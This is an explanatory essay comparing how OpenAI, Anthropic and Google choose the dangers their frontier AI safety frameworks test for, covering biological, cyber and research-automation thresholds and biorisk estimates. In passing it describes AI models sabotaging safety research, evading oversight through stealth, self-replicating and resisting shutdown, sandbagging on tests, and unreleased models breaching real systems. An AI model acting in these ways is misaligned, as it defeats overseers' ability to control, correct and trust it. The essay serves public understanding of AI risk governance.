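# Why frontier AI evaluations concentrate on biological, cyber and autonomy threats

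## What do the three companies test their models for?

Frontier AI evaluations are tests of whether a developer's most capable AI models could cause very large harm, or help someone else cause it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), each publish a safety framework, a document in which the company names the severe dangers it tests for and states what it will do if a model turns out to be capable of them. Each company lists only a few dangers, usually summarized as "biology, cyber and autonomy". That summary is roughly right, but the wording differs a good deal from company to company, and much of the argument over whether they chose the right dangers depends on that wording.

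A risk must be very severe to qualify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead uses the term "catastrophic risk", which covers existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A chatbot giving one person bad medical advice falls far below both thresholds.

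### From a threat to a safeguard

Biological weapons make the clearest example of how the parts fit together, and OpenAI describes its own procedure in some detail.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm, and through whom. Here, that person is a "novice", OpenAI's term for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known biological agent but lacks the skill. The feared result is more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups. OpenAI looks for uplift, meaning how much better the novice does with the model than with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift, since the novice could have read the textbook. For this comparison, OpenAI uses the tools that existed in 2021.

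A company uses its threat model to define a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human involvement.

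The next step is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do (its propensity). OpenAI's biology tests follow five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts wrote the tests, which include troubleshooting a laboratory process that has gone wrong. Other tests check whether the model can act directly, for instance by ordering precursor materials over the internet. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide abilities that a determined attacker might get at. They run it at its strongest settings, with the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a model after its release.

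When a new model scores above the level that OpenAI set in advance as a warning sign, the results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a slower and more expensive study, such as one in which people do real laboratory work. If the group rates the model "High", OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases the model. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who gets access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A second report describes how well they work. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the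 process.

Anthropic already has safeguards of this kind for biology and chemistry, called ASL-3, and promises to maintain or improve them. Its web page logging policy changes includes the design it planned in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). In that design, classifiers (separate AI models trained to spot dangerous content) score the user's prompt and the model's answer as the answer is generated. Slower checks then review the finished text. Another layer looks for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and patches them. Vetted researchers with a legitimate need can get looser settings.

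Each company links its tests to safeguards with an if-then commitment to apply a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular threshold. These commitments vary in strength, and OpenAI's wording is the closest of the three to a plain promise. OpenAI writes that it won't deploy a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards, and that at the Critical level it will halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. It also reserves the right, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, it has listed its own plans separately from what the whole industry ought to do, and it says it cannot commit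 to the industry-wide measures on its own. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a release once the appropriate governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable, and that body may consider what other companies' public models can already do.

### The current lists

The table sets the latest published lists side by side. "Misaligned" here describes a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

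| Danger | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds: significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using non-novel weapons; a substitute for scarce top experts in making novel ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or runs the full production cycle without a human | One critical level, which also covers radiological and nuclear threats: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale. A lower level for significant harm |
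| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | One critical level: enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Two critical levels: AI progress well above historical rates; full automation of any Google team that improves AI capabilities |
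| Misaligned models | Heavily relied-on systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences | No tracked category; related abilities under study | A lower level for stealth and situational awareness |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No tracked category since April 2025 | One critical level, marked exploratory |

OpenAI's column may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants before any large training run continues. It does not seem to have published a new list of dangers by late November. OpenAI was still using the label "Critical"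 on 5 November, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, mainly describes new reviews and containment measures at each stage from training to release.

Only the table's rows for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research have a full threshold in every column. The cyber row has one in two of the three columns.

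The companies agree most on **biology**. Anthropic's first threshold and OpenAI's High level cover nearly the same people, those with the equivalent of an undergraduate science degree and no special skill in weapons. Both companies' upper levels concern new biological agents. Anthropic's describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-class specialists, and a weapon whose consequences would match or exceed those of COVID-19. Google's critical level has no tiers of expertise and depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale".

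The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model will show somewhat less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against the other two, though probably not much less if the models of 2023 gave little help with the hard parts.

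The companies' "biology" categories also cover slightly different ranges of weapons. Google uses the old arms-control grouping of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, while Anthropic's current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

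The most visible move up the scale has been in **cyber**. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, meaning its policy doesn't state a level of hacking ability at which stronger safeguards become due, so "biology, cyber and autonomy" doesn't accurately describe all three frameworks. Anthropic doesn't ignore cyber threats, though. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Anthropic said that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, the Free Press Journal reported. The threats in Anthropic's table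 are also only a minimum for the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, and it can add others.

**Automated AI research** has the most elaborate definitions. The worry is that models that build better models could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives faster than people can prepare for it. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress is running at double its normal rate or Anthropic expects it to, automated research is a plausible cause of much of the speedup, and the trend looks set to accelerate further.

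Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one, and progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make effective scale grow 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years make 9 × 9 = 81 times, so double the rate means a gain of about 81 times in a single year, not 18. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without much contribution from AI itself. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold isn't met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other things slow down and overall progress stays level.

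OpenAI requires a larger jump. One of its two tests for the Critical level is a full model generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. The other test is a research agent with superhuman ability. Google sets one level at the point where a model has been used to accelerate AI development and progress has risen substantially above historical rates as a result. Its higher level is close to Anthropic's first case, but Google requires costs roughly comparable to those of human researchers, while Anthropic accepts up to five times as much.

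These definitions take longer to check than the biology ones. A company can test a model on laboratory questions in an afternoon, but it must watch its own research for some time to learn whether AI progress has doubled. Google acknowledges this and says it may use information about its own pace of work alongside tests of the model.

### Three things called autonomy

Autonomy generally means a model's ability to pursue long tasks without human direction. Safety frameworks have used the word for three separate dangers. The first is the automation of AI research. The second is self-replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires money and computing power to keep itself running, and resists being shut down. The third is long-range action, in which a model carries out a long harmful plan, such as a cyberattack, with no person directing it.

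OpenAI had a single category for all of this, called Model Autonomy, until it split the category up in April 2025. AI self-improvement, its name for research automation, became a tracked category, one of the dangers it tests for at every major release. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" went on the research list, because OpenAI did not consider their threat models mature enough to meet the five criteria it had just introduced. These two risks still have some effect on what OpenAI requires. Once a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself as well as against malicious users.

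Anthropic made a similar change earlier. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, but in October 2024 the company downgraded this to a "checkpoint", a point at which to test further and speed up preparations, because it had come to think that the abilities it first described did not by themselves call for stronger protections. The current table has no row for self-replication. It still covers long-range action in the row on misaligned systems, which concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". This threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, so a very capable model with no access to anything important would not meet it. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could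 interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

Google's framework has no level called autonomy. The closest level, apart from research automation, covers stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when it is good enough at both that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The level is one of the lower, "tracked" levels that version 3.1 introduced for significant risks that arise before the critical ones. Reaching it leads to periodic assessments of what the model might do, including when Google's own staff use it. A model could be good at long tasks and still fall short of this level if it were poor at hiding what it did.

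All three companies have a threshold for research automation, and none still has one for self-replication. Each has written a different provision for a model that acts on its own behalf.

### Earlier lists and other policies

Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind dates its version 1.0 to 17 May 2024. Judging by the changes OpenAI listed when it replaced its first version, that version covered persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Model Autonomy as a single category. Anthropic's October 2024 revision downgraded self-replication and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split that threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Overall, the focus shifted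 from self-replication towards research automation. Anthropic and OpenAI also narrowed CBRN to chemical and biological threats. Google broadened its framework, which now has a level for harmful manipulation, a category OpenAI had called persuasion and dropped.

A danger missing from these lists may still come under another policy. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google to its AI Principles and the wider practices built on them. OpenAI has rules on what customers may do with its products, investigates influence operations, and publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. These policies cover far more of people's everyday use of AI than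 the lists do, but they don't usually tie a measured level of ability to a decision about whether to release a model.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). It has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

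## How does a danger get onto a company's list?

OpenAI has the most explicit rule of the three companies. Since April 2025, a danger has had to meet five criteria to become a tracked category. Google and Anthropic describe their choices in looser terms, and the same danger can qualify under one company's method but not another's.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI defines the criteria roughly as follows:

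1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, by the definition given earlier.
4. **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using tools like those of 2021 and no frontier AI.
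5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome happens, people feel the harm immediately, or it will follow anyway because no feasible remedy exists.

A danger must meet all five criteria to get onto the list. The first and third overlap a good deal, since both require a believable route to severe harm, but the first still rules out dangers that nobody has thought of, because nobody can trace a causal path to them. OpenAI's original framework had a category for these "unknown unknowns", which version 2 removed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

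"Net new" harms can include old kinds of harm that AI puts within reach of more people, because OpenAI's wording covers scale, attacker and cost. States have made nerve agents for decades, for example, but a nerve agent made by a lone chemistry graduate would be new. OpenAI needs this flexibility because it defines its High thresholds as abilities that significantly increase *existing* routes to severe harm. Only the Critical thresholds concern routes with no ready precedent. OpenAI also compares AI with the tools of 2021, so a kind of help that a chatbot has been giving since 2023 still counts as new today.

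"Measurable" differs from the other four because it depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger itself. OpenAI's post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as established areas where the company has mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. A grave danger without a good test stays on the research list. That list includes abilities that need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, and abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked dangers. Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use, seems to be of the second kind.

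The same critic doubts that misuse of biology and cyber abilities is as dangerous as OpenAI's list implies, at least for models that people can reach only through the company's servers. The critic argues that small-scale misuse would probably come first, and that the company could withdraw the model once people noticed. This is a fair point about warning, but it doesn't quite address the fifth criterion, which concerns what happens after a severe harm. It also fits cyberattacks better than engineered pathogens, because the first serious misuse of a pathogen might be catastrophic.

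OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the criteria, but doesn't say which ones. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, dates Meta's text to 3 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI's. Meta organised its framework around six catastrophic outcomes in two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. The first cyber outcome was an end-to-end automated break-in to a corporate network protected according to best practice. The second was the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software.

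OpenAI instead starts with a field of ability, such as cybersecurity, and looks for a threat model within it that qualifies. The results can still be similar. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cyber if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. These criteria are close to Meta's two outcomes, but with a lower threshold.

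### Four dangers against the five criteria

OpenAI describes its choice as a "holistic risk assessment" and doesn't score each danger in the framework, but its comments on individual categories are enough to fill in much of a scorecard. The table uses only those comments, and a dash means OpenAI gives no specific view on that point.

| Criterion | Biological weapons (tracked) | AI self-improvement (tracked) | Nuclear weapons (research list) | Self-replication (research list) |
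|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Novices could make known agents, so attacks by non-state groups would become more likely and frequent | OpenAI calls the risk plausible | Much of the necessary expertise is classified, and there are large physical barriers | Threat model not yet mature enough |
| Measurable | Expert-written tests cover five stages of making a weapon | Has its own evaluations, distinct from those for other kinds of autonomy | Impossible to study fully outside a classified setting | – |
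| Severe | A novel agent of the worst class could kill millions | Severe consequences possible but hard to predict | Probably much graver than radiological weapons | Severe harm is part of the definition |
| Net new | Thresholds for novices count only help beyond the tools of 2021 | OpenAI calls the risk net new | – | – |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Society has few safeguards against a novel agent | "Potentially irremediable" | – | – |

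The table has more gaps on the right than on the left because OpenAI says more about why it tracks some dangers than about which criteria the others failed to meet.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a severe danger that OpenAI removed from its list. OpenAI says that basic facts about nuclear weapon design are public, but that making a working weapon takes a great deal of further information and expertise, which governments keep classified. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and would have to solve problems of ballistics. OpenAI concludes that it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

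Two of the criteria seem to matter here. Secrecy mainly makes the danger hard to measure, because a company can't easily write and mark a test when it isn't allowed to know the right answers. The physical barriers bear more on plausibility, because even an attacker who got all the missing knowledge from a model would still need enriched uranium or plutonium. Biological weapons have physical requirements too, but in OpenAI's threat model what a novice lacks is skill, which an AI model might provide.

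When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, it kept its safeguards against helping with high-risk questions about weapons, and it still tests how well the models refuse. OpenAI says it would raise its safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model turned out to have the ability. Google faces the same secrecy and physical barriers but kept nuclear and radiological threats in its critical level for weapons.

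Autonomy was a different problem because the old category combined dangers that a model could pose separately. OpenAI separated out self-improvement because it saw a distinct risk of a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities. It also had different tests for self-improvement. A model that is good at improving training code may be bad at renting servers under a false name, so a single autonomy score would be a poor measure of either ability. After splitting the category into three, OpenAI could track self-improvement at every release without claiming to understand the other two parts equally well.

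OpenAI also defined self-replication narrowly. The model must keep itself running and commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm, all without using abilities that another tracked category covers. A model that paid for its servers by hacking banks would presumably fall largely under cyber. Excluding such cases leaves a smaller danger, for which it is harder to write a convincing threat model. However, OpenAI expects self-replication to become a tracked category, and the response it lists is to make that change.

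### How Google and Anthropic choose

Google starts from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each critical level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow such a path. Suppose an attack requires a model to find a software flaw, write code to exploit it and spread through a network unnoticed. A model that can do only the first two cannot carry out the attack. Google can therefore treat a model below all its levels as an acceptable risk to release, as far as these dangers go. This reasoning depends on Google having found the right paths, since one it missed might require fewer abilities.

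Google is much less explicit about the earlier step, choosing which areas to search for paths. It considers a wide range of risks, using its internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research, and picks the areas where it thinks significant or severe risks are most likely to arise. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's five tests, which an outsider could apply to a new danger. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, because the science is still developing.

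Anthropic promises in its current policy that each risk report will set out the criteria it used to choose its threat models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under that policy, lists four. First, Anthropic looks for a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. Second, AI must have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute. Third, kinds of attack that have historically been rare or not very damaging get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. The fourth criterion covers further considerations, including whether work on one threat would help with others and how hard it would be to spot the threat early and respond.

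For the first criterion, Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damages by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results. By that measure, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths is as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of 10,000 deaths, because both come to 1,000 expected deaths. Often, though, Anthropic just reasons informally about which threats are both likely and damaging.

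This reasoning explains why sabotage is on Anthropic's list. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The tampering might not kill anyone directly, but Anthropic reasons that if it made a later global catastrophe 50% more likely, the added expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic also wants early experience with the kinds of problem that sabotage presents, which is one of its "additional factors".

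AI research automation is on these lists largely for a similar reason. Google calls it a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" because it could contribute to harm through misuse, misaligned models or wider disruption. Anthropic includes it partly because it could speed up the other threats in its table. So a danger can get onto these lists by making other dangers worse, even if it doesn't kill people directly.

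Anthropic's four criteria do not include measurability. Anthropic calls its threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons "inherently uncertain" but still includes it in the table. It may even give priority to a threat that is hard to spot early, because prevention then matters more than response. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's second criterion, because early signs of a threat in the world are different from a model's test results. But a serious, poorly understood danger is more likely to get onto Anthropic's list than OpenAI's.

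Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields.

The companies also differ over precedent. Under its "net new" criterion, OpenAI favours outcomes that nobody could achieve before, and it says that such risks may need strong safeguards even though the harms have never happened. Anthropic starts out more sceptical of scenarios without a track record, but makes an exception where AI might change the historical pattern. Since that is exactly what people fear from AI, the exception could admit almost anything. Anthropic defends a short list by saying that concentrating on a few risks should produce better safeguards and analysis than spreading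 its efforts over many.

### Why does Anthropic have no cyber threshold?

In an earlier version of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability for "ongoing assessment", without a threshold. It said that it wasn't yet clear where to set one or what safeguards should follow. It added that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities. By contrast, it saw no clear reason to expect defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to improve enough to offset the danger.

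That explanation comes from a version of the policy that Anthropic has since replaced. The main text of the current version contains no cyber threshold and no reason for leaving one out. The August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to 14 August, kept the same focus. Its three threat models were misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

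In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls the omission of cyber risks odd, "even now". He says he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them. That argument would fit Anthropic's criteria. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so they are likely enough to qualify, but none so far has destabilised the world in the way that Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk requires. This explanation is inferred, and Anthropic may have other reasons.

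Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it takes cyber risk seriously even without a threshold for it. It kept its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities, although its policy did not require it to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, recounts that Anthropic then launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, and waited to release a public version until it had safeguards ready. According to the same post, Anthropic also uses tests it considers high-risk to judge whether a distillation attack, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of Anthropic's models, has succeeded. It looks for improvement on these tests, which cover coding, cyber-offence and biology, so it evidently has cyber tests.

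### How independent are the three lists?

All three companies arrived at biology and automated research, and two of them added a full cyber threshold. Because they didn't study the problem separately, their agreement is weaker evidence that they found the right dangers than it would be if they had.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each been reading or talking to other AI companies when they wrote their safety policies. Anthropic says it designed its 2025 policy in the spirit of a framework introduced by METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation. It chose its dangers with the help of commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, public research and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI also draws on the Forum, as well as on the US government and outside experts. It took some of its criteria from Meta, and says its reports on capabilities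 and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google says the wider discussion of safety frameworks informed its own, and cites METR, the Forum, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK government guidance in a footnote.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) shows how similar companies' views had become. It lists features shared by the selected risks: severe effects on a large scale, a credible pathway to extreme harm, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible. These closely match three of OpenAI's five criteria. OpenAI can't have taken its criteria from the report, which came out two months later, in June 2025. The report may just have recorded what companies were already doing.

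Governments pushed in the same direction. Anthropic says its 2025 policy helped it meet commitments it had made to the White House in 2023 and under the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. When Meta published its framework in February 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum post predicted several more within a week, because companies wanted to appear to meet their Seoul summit promises before a deadline at the Paris summit. A company writing a framework to a deadline has an obvious reason to consult existing ones. Meta's list has since moved closer to the others. The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the original two domains. Meta may have followed its competitors or responded to the same evidence.

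The lists' common origins don't make them wrong, since companies that consult the same biosecurity experts may be consulting the right ones. But the three lists together are perhaps slightly stronger evidence than one well-informed list, and certainly weaker evidence than three independent findings.

The companies' disagreements are more informative than their agreements, because they arose despite so much shared advice. OpenAI and Google reached different conclusions about nuclear weapons and manipulation, and Anthropic decided against a cyber threshold, which the other two have. Only biological weapons and AI research automation passed all three companies' selection methods, including Anthropic's, which doesn't require a danger to be measurable. Cyber has weaker support from the selection process than its usual listing alongside biological and autonomy threats suggests.

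## Are these the gravest harms AI could cause?

All three companies prioritize dangers that could cause enormous damage. The usual argument for this is based on expected loss, which is a harm's probability multiplied by its size. Anthropic sometimes estimates this when choosing which threats to focus on. If harms differ enough in size, a few very rare events can account for most of the expected loss, so a company that prepared only for common accidents would leave most of it unaddressed.

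The argument works only if large events are not too much rarer than small ones. In the table's two invented examples, an event that kills ten times as many people is five times as rare (example A) or twenty times as rare (example B).

| Deaths in one event | A: chance per year | A: expected deaths per year | B: chance per year | B: expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
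| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 200 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 250 | 400 | 1 in 4,000 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 800 | 1 in 80,000 | 12.5 |

In A, expected deaths are 1,500 a year, and more than half come from an event that happens once in 1,250 years. In B, they are about 188 a year, and more than half come from the smallest event. The largest events contribute the most expected deaths as long as events ten times as large are less than ten times as rare.

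Epidemics seem to behave like example A, with most of the average toll coming from events that almost never happen. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, compared estimates from research on past epidemics, some of it covering epidemics as far back as 1600. Most put the average toll of a large epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When Righetti left out the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

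### A calculation for one kind of attack

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, also estimated the expected loss from one particular threat, a person or very small group who makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The estimate leaves out states, as well as agents such as anthrax that don't cause epidemics. It depends on six quantities:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
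- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share of those could also get past the practical obstacles and the police
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could do it, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year, and it would kill 2.5 million people on average. Multiplying the last two figures gives 0.0015 × 2,500,000 = 3,750 expected deaths a year. Righetti's headline figure is 2,000, the median of many simulations that draw each uncertain quantity from a range.

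Righetti then supposes that an AI model enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack to a satisfactory standard. This raises the number of capable people to 981,000. The risk of an epidemic rises less steeply, to about 1% a year, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than biology PhDs are. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year, or to 52,000 if AI or another technology also helped attackers discover more dangerous viruses.

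These medians probably understate the expected loss, which depends on the mean. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from about 1,200 to 305,000, so the high values lie much further from the median than the low ones. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, a common assumption for quantities like this, the mean would be about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year.

### How severe is severe enough?

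The companies' documents set very different minimum sizes for a harm:

| Document | Deaths and injuries | Money | Must it be one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic, novel weapons threshold | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Same comparison | Yes |

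If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the threshold in the governance framework OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements is 40 times lower in deaths and 200 times lower in money than the one in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the definitions may differ because the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic uses a far higher comparison, COVID-19, which Righetti estimates caused about 20 million excess deaths over three years, 10,000 times the 2,000 figure.

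OpenAI's older framework also sets a much higher bar for purely financial harm than for deaths. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, using a figure from FEMA, the US disaster agency. At that rate, 2,000 deaths are valued at $17.5 billion, but a harm without casualties must reach $200 billion to qualify, more than eleven times as much. In the governance framework, the financial bar is a little over twice the value of 50 lives. This difference matters most for cyberattacks, which mainly cause financial harm.

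None of these thresholds includes a probability. OpenAI asks separately whether a harm is plausible, but a plausible harm can still be very unlikely. Righetti values the AI scenario's additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's threshold is "hundreds of billions", and it applies to the harm itself rather than the expected loss per year. A single epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would easily qualify, however unlikely it was.

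### What do forecasters expect from biology?

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), reports a larger panel's estimates of biological risk. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The panel had 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI models had reached particular levels of ability by early 2026.

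The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. That increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would mean about 30,000 more a year.

Most of the panel expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not then raise their estimate of the annual risk to 1.5%. Some months after o3 passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The comparison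 isn't exact, because the panels were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, the fivefold increase in the first study may partly reflect how surprising the panel would have found such fast progress, rather than how much harm a model with that score could do.

Parry and colleagues repeated their survey after a laboratory trial found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help in completing three core tasks. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median estimate was 0.7%.

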